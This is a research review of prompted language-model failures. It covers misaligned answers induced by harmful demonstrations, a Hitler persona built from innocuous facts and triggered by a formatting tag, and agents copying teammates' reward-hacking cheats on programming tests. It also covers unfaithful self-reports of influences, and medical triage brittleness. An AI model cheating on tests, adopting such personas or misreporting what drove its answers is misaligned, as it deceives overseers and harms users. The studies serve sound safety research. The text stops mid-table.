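Documents and demonstrations differ in several ways at once. The documents had a heading and no questions, and the demonstrations ended with a space for the next reply. To separate these features, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice to Gemini in eight ways and collected 128 answers for each:

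| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that manner | 68.0% |

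The question-and-answer layout did almost nothing on its own. The rate rose sharply only when the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue.

To test whether a request to continue lowers a model's standards regardless of the preceding text, the researchers also used it after safe advice on the same subjects, matched in length to within two words. On the 35 unrelated questions, the request produced misaligned answers 54.3% of the time after harmful advice and never after safe advice. Without the request, harmful advice about money produced no misaligned answers, and harmful advice about sports produced them 1.4% of the time. In this experiment, harmful advice was necessary for misaligned answers but rarely produced them without the request.

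A model that receives harmful advice and a request to continue in the same way is following an instruction, and Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following would predict the pattern. The plain demonstrations are more troubling because they contained no such request.

The apparent source of the text also had a large effect on only one of the two models tested. The researchers placed the financial advice either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in a software tool's output, then asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini gave misaligned answers 52.4% of the time when the advice was in the assistant's turns and 44.8% when it was in the tool output. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 35.2% and 1.0%. A developer who moves stored text from tool outputs into the conversation history could therefore introduce a problem in Grok.

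None of this identifies the mechanism inside the network. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, Liu and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that distinguished harmful text that the model was to continue from the other combinations. But steering the model along this direction changed its behaviour no more clearly than steering along control directions. Cheng and Zhang's patching experiment likewise found a signal that researchers could read but could not use to control the answer.

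### Models that showed little or no effect

Other models reacted less, or not at all. Demonstrations of financial advice led Grok 4.1 to give misaligned answers 10.9% of the time, compared with none after documents. With false beliefs, which are not harmful in themselves, the gap between demonstrations and documents was 16.4 points in Gemini, 12.5 in Grok and 6.2 in Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers with either format.

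Those three zeros come from a screening test with only 32 answers per condition. A model with Kimi's rate of 6.2% would have about a one-in-eight chance of giving no misaligned answers in 32 ($0.938^{32} \approx 0.13$). The test therefore rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not a small one. Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent difference between the two forms with up to 128 demonstrations. Most of them refused to answer or became incoherent.

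In Gemini, the rate for financial advice was 40.6% after two demonstrations and 39.7% after eight, but fell to 7.8% after 64. This is the reverse of the crossover in the log-odds formula, where consistent evidence keeps pushing the model towards the new behaviour. Refusals became more common in the longer prompts, so a long run of bad advice may make the model more likely to treat the whole prompt as harmful. However, the researchers used only one set of examples at each length, so the added examples may have been less effective.

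### Harmless facts that add up to a harmful persona

Examples that are harmless individually can produce harmful behaviour together. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models biographical questions with answers that were true of Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace near the German border or a taste in music. No single answer identified him or expressed a political view. With about six of these facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name and family as Hitler half the time. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53.

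The size of the fall depended on the questions and the model. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity in up to about 90% of answers, but its score on the original five questions stayed between 70 and 80. Lists of facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially no effect, even with 90 entries. Berczi and colleagues think the effect needs a coherent character that was common in the training text.

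This is more consistent with Liu and colleagues' results than it first appears. They found that a description of a reckless persona, with no examples, also made Gemini's answers misaligned. Perhaps the context must supply evidence of a harmful character, which can come from bad advice, a description or a set of innocent facts. The model may also be treating the biography as an invitation to play a role, which some users would want. In that case, the error is continuing the role in answers to other questions when nobody asked for that.

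Berczi and colleagues also made the persona depend on formatting. They put a tag around each biographical fact and mixed in an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then adopted the persona almost every time a question had the tag, and mostly answered as the assistant when it didn't. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. A tester who asked only untagged questions could have missed the persona and approved the prompt.

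### Why a content filter or a single test is not enough

These experiments show problems with two common ways of checking a prompt. A filter for harmful text would remove the documents that did almost no harm and let each biographical fact through. Testing on a single model can also mislead, because the same eight demonstrations may badly affect one model and leave another unchanged.

Whether narrow examples change unrelated behaviour depends on the combination of the model, the examples and how they are presented, so a test has to cover that combination. It also has to include questions on subjects the examples don't mention. A small change to a product can make an old test result irrelevant. For example, a team might store customer-service replies as reference documents and later reuse them as demonstrations of good service. The text would be the same, but any bad replies in it would now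 be presented to the model as examples to follow.

Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence with a search system that retrieved a mixture of safe and harmful documents. When Gemini received the results as evidence, 1.0% of its answers to questions about money and 2.6% of those about sports were unsafe. When the prompt asked it to follow the behaviour in the same results, these rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. The behaviour spread less to unrelated questions, and for money the spread was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

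### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Agents working in a group read what the others have done, so each agent's work serves as an example for the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects cheating on programming problems. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Every problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code aimed at the test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the fault.

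Vaid ran 17 experiments and recorded the design and predictions for each in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of these cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

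The contrast between 94% and 7% overstates the effect of the example. Teams also received a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record and no such sentence. The cheats in the first team experiment also came from real teammates, and a problem that led one agent to cheat was probably more likely to lead the others to cheat.

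A later experiment avoided the second difficulty by planting accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single example raised cheating by 41 to 77 percentage points. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

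Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a second problem, which had an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. This is consistent with the influence coming from the conversation that remained in the context.

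Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any label. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On one problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. Cheating can therefore spread through a large network, but two problems are too few to estimate how often it would.

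### Permission, method or an impossible task

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission by showing that the rule doesn't really apply, or it may supply a method, as any demonstration does.

The labels provide the best evidence that agents treat past examples as permission. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it was rejected, unlabelled or later overturned. Adding a note that auditors had since withdrawn the approval reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The accepted label also made warnings less effective. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

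Permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents adopted cheats that the record marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Even without a teammate, showing agents a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60. The agents that cheated wrote their own code, so they took an approach from the example instead of copying its text.

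The cheating may also be partly a response to conflicting instructions, since agents were given both a rule and an apparently impossible condition for acceptance. Agents can learn from the record that honest work fails, even when it contains no cheating. Of those that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Testing agents on a hard but solvable problem would help separate the influence of other agents from the effect of this conflict.

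In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary programming tasks and examples of code from other tasks. The examples came from small models that had learned to cheat during training. After seeing five examples of one type of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73.0%, compared with 15.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.2% for GPT-5.5. A second type, which looked less like normal supporting code, reached only 15.2% in Opus 4.7 and 28.0% in Gemini.

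The ranking of models differs from Vaid's, where the GPT models copied the cheats and Claude did not. The two studies used different model versions and cheats, and Hu and colleagues note that a low rate can mean a model failed to recognise or reproduce the trick. This is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's result in Vaid's study, since it identified the faulty test every time. Resistance to harmful advice is also not enough to tell whether a model will copy cheats. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no effect in Liu and colleagues' short screen, but the previous version copied most of the cheats of one type.

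In both copied cheating and in-context emergent misalignment, examples of bad conduct in the context change a model's behaviour, and cues about how to treat the examples make a large difference. But Vaid's "new tasks" were more programming problems with a faulty test, so they were much closer to the examples than a question about loneliness is to investment advice. Cheating also had an obvious purpose, since it was the only way to pass. Neither Vaid nor Hu and colleagues report whether agents that had copied a cheat also gave worse answers to questions unrelated to programming. Checking this would be the most direct test of whether the two effects share a mechanism.

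## Finding the cause of a failure and predicting the next one

Suppose a gas company uses a language model to sort customers' messages into "urgent" and "routine", with 40 demonstrations in the prompt. The model labels a report of a gas smell "routine", and an engineer has to find out why and whether it will happen again.

### Reproducing the failure

The engineer reruns the prompt, and this time the model answers "urgent". Random sampling can cause such a change, but identical prompts can also give different answers at temperature zero, the setting that turns sampling off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical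 for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore change the logits very slightly. This matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but every later token then depends on which one is chosen.

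Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. A company that runs its own server can accept the slower speed, while one that uses a provider's model depends on the provider to make that choice.

An engineer may also be unable to reproduce an error because the provider has changed the model since. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a vendor's blog post, providers update weights and server settings without notice, and a field called `system_fingerprint` exists to detect such changes.

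The engineer therefore learns little from a single rerun. If the error occurs in 0.8% of runs, as "New York City" does, the engineer needs about 373 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Checking a fix takes just as many runs.

### Removing one part at a time

If the error recurs often enough to study, the engineer can look for the part of the context that caused it. The simplest form of context attribution is leave-one-out, which deletes one part and measures how much less likely the original response becomes:

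$$\text{score}_i = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } s_i)$$

Here $R$ is the response, $C$ is the full context and $s_i$ is the deleted part, such as a demonstration or a sentence. One pass through the network gives the probability of the original response, so the model doesn't have to generate a new one. But each deleted part needs its own pass, so scoring every token of a 100,000-token context takes 100,000 passes.

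*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed by reusing earlier computations, substituting a smaller model and testing large sections before their sentences. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved that the number of passes need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their method estimates all the effects to within an error $\varepsilon$ using a number of passes proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of passes. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out. Each pass also takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the experiments used a model with only 1 billion weights.

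A faster calculation doesn't help when two parts of the context do the same job. Suppose that two of the gas company's demonstrations wrongly label a gas smell "routine", with these invented results:

| Faulty demonstrations in the prompt | Probability of "routine" | Log-odds of "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 2.2 |
| Only the first | 90% | 2.2 |
| Only the second | 90% | 2.2 |
| Neither | 10% | −2.2 |

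Deleting either demonstration alone changes nothing, so both score zero, but deleting both cuts the probability of the error from 90% to 10%. An engineer who trusted the scores would rule out both demonstrations that caused the failure. Testing whether each demonstration is sufficient to cause the error, instead of whether it is necessary, would identify them, because a prompt with only one of the two still produces the error. However, removing the other demonstrations may also remove information the model needs, which can cause new errors.

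Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that a required fact was repeated for about a fifth of the questions they checked in a long-document benchmark. For each of four models, they took questions with such copies that the model had answered correctly, and hid first only the location listed as the source, then every copy they had found as well. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct in the first test but not in the second. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 94% of its correct answers when only the listed source was hidden and 53% when all the copies were. These percentages are rough because each model was tested on only 25 to 32 questions.

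### Removing many parts at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that deletes many parts at once:

1. Keep or delete each part at random, with equal probability. Record the choices as a list $v$ of ones and zeros.
2. Measure $f(v)$, the probability of the original response given what remains.
3. Repeat this $n$ times, for example 32.
4. Find the weights that best predict the log-odds of the response from the parts present.

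The last step solves

$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( \log \frac{f(v_k)}{1-f(v_k)} - b - \sum_i w_i v_{k,i} \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of part $i$. The term with $\lambda$ pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

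Ignoring the $\lambda$ term, each of the two faulty demonstrations now scores 2.2, because it raises the log-odds by 4.4 in the half of the random prompts where the other is missing and has no effect in the other half. The engineer therefore finds both. But the fit wrongly predicts that deleting one of them from the full prompt will lower the log-odds by 2.2, when nothing will change. The scores also shrink quickly as copies multiply. With five copies, the other four are all missing in only one prompt out of 16, so each copy scores about 0.3. Yuan and colleagues observed this splitting of credit among copies in practice.

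Adding a weight for the pair fixes the prediction. If $x$ and $y$ are 1 when the respective demonstration is present and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{log-odds} = -2.2 + 4.4x + 4.4y - 4.4xy$$

reproduces all four rows of the table. The difficulty is finding the right pair, since 40 demonstrations form 780 pairs and far more larger groups. Butler (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, narrows the search using the observation that when a large group matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. This reconstructed the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than single-part scores did, with a tenth of the model runs that an earlier method for interactions needed.

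Some methods discount repetition. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) credits a part of the context only for what the rest does not supply. This helps to find unique evidence, but two identical faulty demonstrations would each receive little credit. The paper also notes that deleting the user's question disrupts almost any answer, so the question can receive most of the credit even though it didn't cause the failure.

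For models for tabular data, *TICDA* (2026) estimates each demonstration's influence from a simpler regression fitted to the context. It flags demonstrations whose labels the rest of the context does not support, which can help find labelling mistakes.

### How accurate the scores are, and what they cost

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares four methods on three open-weight models. The table shows results for the largest, Qwen3-32B. The first column of figures is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals, averaged over three datasets. The other two columns, from cybersecurity questions with six passages each, show the share of the accuracy gain from the passages that remained with only the top-scoring passage, and the share lost without it.

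| Method | Predicting removals | Benefit kept with only the top passage | Benefit lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.84 | 57% | 7% |
| AttriBoT | 0.82 | 56% | 7% |
| TracLLM | 0.70 | 86% | 25% |
| TokenShapley | 0.30 | 62% | 5% |

ContextCite best predicted how removing passages changes the probability of a response. Deleting its top passage removed only 7% of the benefit, even though that passage by itself provided 57%. Overlap between passages would explain this. TracLLM, which combines leave-one-out scores with a search through long contexts, was better at finding a passage that could support the right answer by itself.

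Attribution works best when one unusual sentence causes the failure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

Deleting text to measure its influence works much less well when the context repeats something the model learned in training, because the model can still use what it learned. A low score can then mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents. When Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned their models on some of the material, agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

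*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether attribution scores can separate claims that came from the context from claims that came from memory. In pairs with one claim of each kind, leave-one-out scored the claim from the context higher 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ContextCite did so 51% of the time on the one model tested, even with 64 removals per claim. Both methods did poorly at tracing where a claim came from, but an engineer who only wants to know whether deleting a passage will change the answer can still test that directly.

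Methods can also look accurate because they find the evidence a person would choose. *Jevidence* (2026) trained a system on leave-one-out scores, and the system matched human-marked evidence better than those scores did, even on questions where the model didn't need the document. Such a system is useful for checking whether an answer is right, but it could send an engineer looking for the cause of an error to a passage that had no effect.

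Costs have fallen since ContextCite, which needs at least 32 extra passes per answer. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each removal in light of earlier results and need up to 30% fewer model queries than existing approaches. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how far to trust each attention head as a sign of influence. The score of a part is then a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

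$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{h} \theta_h \, A_{h,i}$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention from head $h$ to part $i$ and $\theta_h$ is the learned weight. Learning the weights takes about 64,000 passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one pass and is about as accurate as methods that need 32 or more. Simply averaging the heads gave poor results on some models. The method requires access to attention weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

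### Asking the model

It would take less work to ask the model why it answered "routine". A reasoning model's written steps might also mention the responsible demonstration. Researchers test such explanations by planting a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model mentions the cue in cases where it changed the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in its reasoning in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

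In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models to end each reply to the user with a line naming the information they had relied on. A user's suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four tries when it was absent. Nine models named influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 71% and 55% of cases, but they also named 65% and 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

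Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates of correct reports for influential and non-influential suggestions. For GPT-5.5 it is (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66, the highest of the eleven, while guessing would give 0.50. Such reports may suggest a cause to test, but they are too unreliable to establish it.

A model's written reasoning can reveal more than its final answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in open-weight reasoning models.

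Models can be trained to report more accurately what influenced their answers. Zhou's team compared four open-weight models' answers with and without each piece of information, corrected the final lines to match, and fine-tuned the models on the result. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. But training only on user suggestions made the models worse at reporting other influences, such as retrieved passages. A team that wants reliable reports therefore has to train on the kinds of context its product uses.

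Other studies find that reasoning models explain their answers more faithfully than ordinary models, but still not reliably. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the test used only one type of cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same pattern on standard benchmarks without planted cues. These tests may be harsher than everyday use, because a model can adopt a suggested answer without writing anything about it but may need written steps to work through a long calculation. Those steps are then more likely to show where the model went wrong.

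### Looking inside the network

Circuit tracing tries to show how a model gets from one prompt to one answer. It replaces the network's feed-forward blocks with an approximation made of more readable features, then graphs how those features influenced each other and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic also said that understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

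The gas company's prompt is much longer than that. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why a head attended to one demonstration rather than another. This is a serious gap when studying failures of in-context learning, because function vectors depend on which demonstrations the heads attend to. For now, an engineer is likely to learn more from an hour of removal tests than from a circuit graph, although the graph might reveal a faulty method that no removal test would.

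### Why a good average can hide a bad prompt

After correcting the two faulty demonstrations, the engineer wants to know how often the new prompt will fail. The usual check is to measure average accuracy on a sample of messages. Suppose that 999 messages in 1,000 never cause an error and the remaining one causes an error half the time. Average accuracy is then 99.95%, and a test on 100 random messages has a 90% chance of missing the bad one. Brittlebench's averages can also hide such failures, and the formula for predicting crossovers covers only behaviour that someone has already measured.

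Even tiny risks add up when a product handles many queries. If query $i$ causes the failure with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

With 100,000 queries at 0.001% each, this is 63%. A test on 1,000 of them would find no failure 99% of the time.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring the probability of the failure instead of recording whether it happened. They can often read this probability from the model's output, or estimate it from many samples. They then look at how it grows among the riskiest queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ reaches. Their forecast assumes that, for large $n$,

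$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants $c$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. An invented case shows how this works. Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 fails once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by two thirds:

| Queries, $n$ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
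|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, $Q(n)$ | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |

A team that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. According to the forecast, though, a deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include one query that fails about once in 60 tries.

The main experiments used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 queries and used the results to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

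For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, because it used the behaviour of typical queries to predict the extremes. The two methods differed more in forecasting how many queries would exceed a chosen level of risk. The tail method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the bell curve by a factor of more than 2,000.

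They also tested 100,000 harmless-looking system prompts, which told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assist in fields such as sales or medicine. They tried to forecast how likely the model would be to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question under the worst of these prompts. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. This test is closer to the engineer's problem because nobody was trying to provoke the failure.

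The forecast assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption, as does a new type of customer. The curve is also fitted to only ten queries, so another test set can give a noticeably different forecast. Some models recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, which makes test results less representative of deployment.

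### Why the best prompt can look arbitrary

An engineer can't reliably judge by reading which wording or demonstrations are safest, because prompts don't always work as people expect. In *Why is prompting hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) found that this is true even for models that only predict coin flips, which were simple enough for the researchers to try every possible prompt up to a certain length.

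In one experiment, the training data came from two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The goal was to prompt the model to predict flips of the 70% coin. A typical prompt of ten flips from that coin would contain seven heads and three tails, but the best prompt was all heads. By Bayes' rule, a prompt is stronger evidence for the 70% coin the more likely that coin is to produce it relative to the other. Seven heads and three tails are $(0.7/0.2)^7 \times (0.3/0.8)^3$, or about 340, times as likely with the 70% coin, while ten heads are $(0.7/0.2)^{10}$, or about 276,000, times as likely. The all-heads prompt therefore identifies the coin most clearly, even though the 70% coin would produce it less than 3% of the time.

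The best prompt depends on the training data as well as the task. When the training coins could have any bias with equal probability, the best long prompts for the same task did contain about 70% heads. Someone who saw only the best prompts from the two cases could not explain the difference without the training data, which developers usually can't see for a commercial language model.

Expert demonstrations also worked less well as prompts than expected. Wenliang and colleagues trained models on records of players of varying skill choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. A model prompted with an expert's play earned less than with the best prompt, and even less than with a prompt in which the player never tried the second machine. The best prompt achieved the same result as expert demonstrations at a quarter of the length.

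Testing more examples did not always identify the best prompt more reliably, because many prompts were almost equally good and the top rank depended on chance. In a similar result with language models and film reviews, the researchers rarely identified the best of their candidate prompts with 250 reviews, and needed about 1,700 to do so half the time. The winning prompt did not always express the sentiment it was meant to produce.

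Coin flips are far simpler than language, so these results can't be used to predict how a particular frontier model will respond. They suggest that a strange but effective prompt, like those in *Spurious Prompts*, doesn't necessarily mean the network is badly built. Even an ideal predictor can respond best to a prompt that looks wrong to someone who doesn't know its training data.

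## Controlling prompted models where errors are costly

The gas company's engineer can correct two faulty demonstrations but can't guarantee how the model will label the next message about a gas smell. Anyone who uses a prompted model for work with serious consequences has the same problem. The best measurements of the problem's effects come from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's advice with doctors' advice.

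### How patients' wording changes medical advice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited just over 200 patient cases for *The Medium is the Message*. Some were health questions from a Reddit forum, and the rest were cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a question from the patient. The nine edits included typos, extra spaces and rewrites in a more anxious or colourful tone. Four models answered each version three times. Another model recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

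The model's advice sometimes changes even when the message stays the same, so the researchers subtracted how often it changed between repeated answers to the original message. The table gives the difference in percentage points. The last column covers patients who needed more care but whom the model told to manage at home only after the message was changed.

| Edit | Changed advice on managing at home | Changed advice on seeing a clinician | Wrongly told to manage at home |
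|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

The four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) are all outdated. A small model, Llama 3 8B, rewrote the tone of the messages and classified the answers, so it may have altered some symptoms or misclassified some advice. In a second experiment, on more than 1,300 exam-style cases, every edit lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Edits as different as using capital letters and removing gender had almost the same effect, which suggests that something other than the edits may have contributed to the drop.

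A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave edited cases to ten physicians as well as to models. Three physicians judged each version of a case, and none saw two versions of the same case. Their majority verdict on the original counted as the correct answer. On unedited cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. A colourful rewrite lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 15.9. Google's medical model MedGemma 27B had the lowest accuracy on unedited cases but never lost more than 3.6 points.

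Because some rewrites may have changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over four edits, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases where their majority was stable favours them. The models are old or small, so their losses are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

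The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the first, edits made the models more likely to recommend sending home people who needed care. In the second, most models recommended too much care, and edits often made this worse. A hospital therefore can't correct the problem by always adjusting the recommendations towards more care, or always towards less.

### When members of the public write the prompts

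*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), an Oxford-led randomised trial, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they would normally consult. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases respectively, no better than the control group.

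Much of this gap arose because people left out symptoms and sometimes overlooked a correct suggestion, not because of brittleness. But wording played a part in at least one case. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. All three models are now outdated.

*Clinical prompts reshape LLM accuracy in otolaryngology* (Yesil, 2026) compared prompts in formal medical terms with prompts in lay language for ear, nose and throat cases. The cases came from 80 consecutive outpatients at two university hospitals and 40 published case reports. Two specialists graded the replies from ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replies to lay prompts were less accurate on medical history, symptoms and primary diagnosis. Accuracy on the primary diagnosis was 54.6% for moderately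 complex cases and 28.7% for complex ones. Yesil reports that the effect of wording was statistically significant but does not give its size. Newer models have since replaced all three tested.

Lay wording may do harm partly by leaving out information. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *This Treatment Works, Right?* by giving eight models the same clinical trial abstracts with every version of a question. They compared positive and negative phrasings, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", and used a model judge to record the direction of the evidence in each reply. Two replies to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, while replies to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time. Plain language made no significant difference to agreement.

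Framing reduced agreement by about four points, while nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when the wording didn't change. The effect was larger when a simulated patient kept pressing the same view over four messages, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are more recent than those in the Oxford trial but no longer current. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so it can't establish that lay wording is harmless.

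### The form of the answer

The output format a deployer requires can affect a model's triage advice more than the patient's wording does. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) suspected that the test's instructions caused these errors, because they required a choice from A to D and ruled out clarifying questions.

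They tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy averaged 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them. They then took one asthma emergency and changed only the form of the answer, with 25 runs per model:

| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
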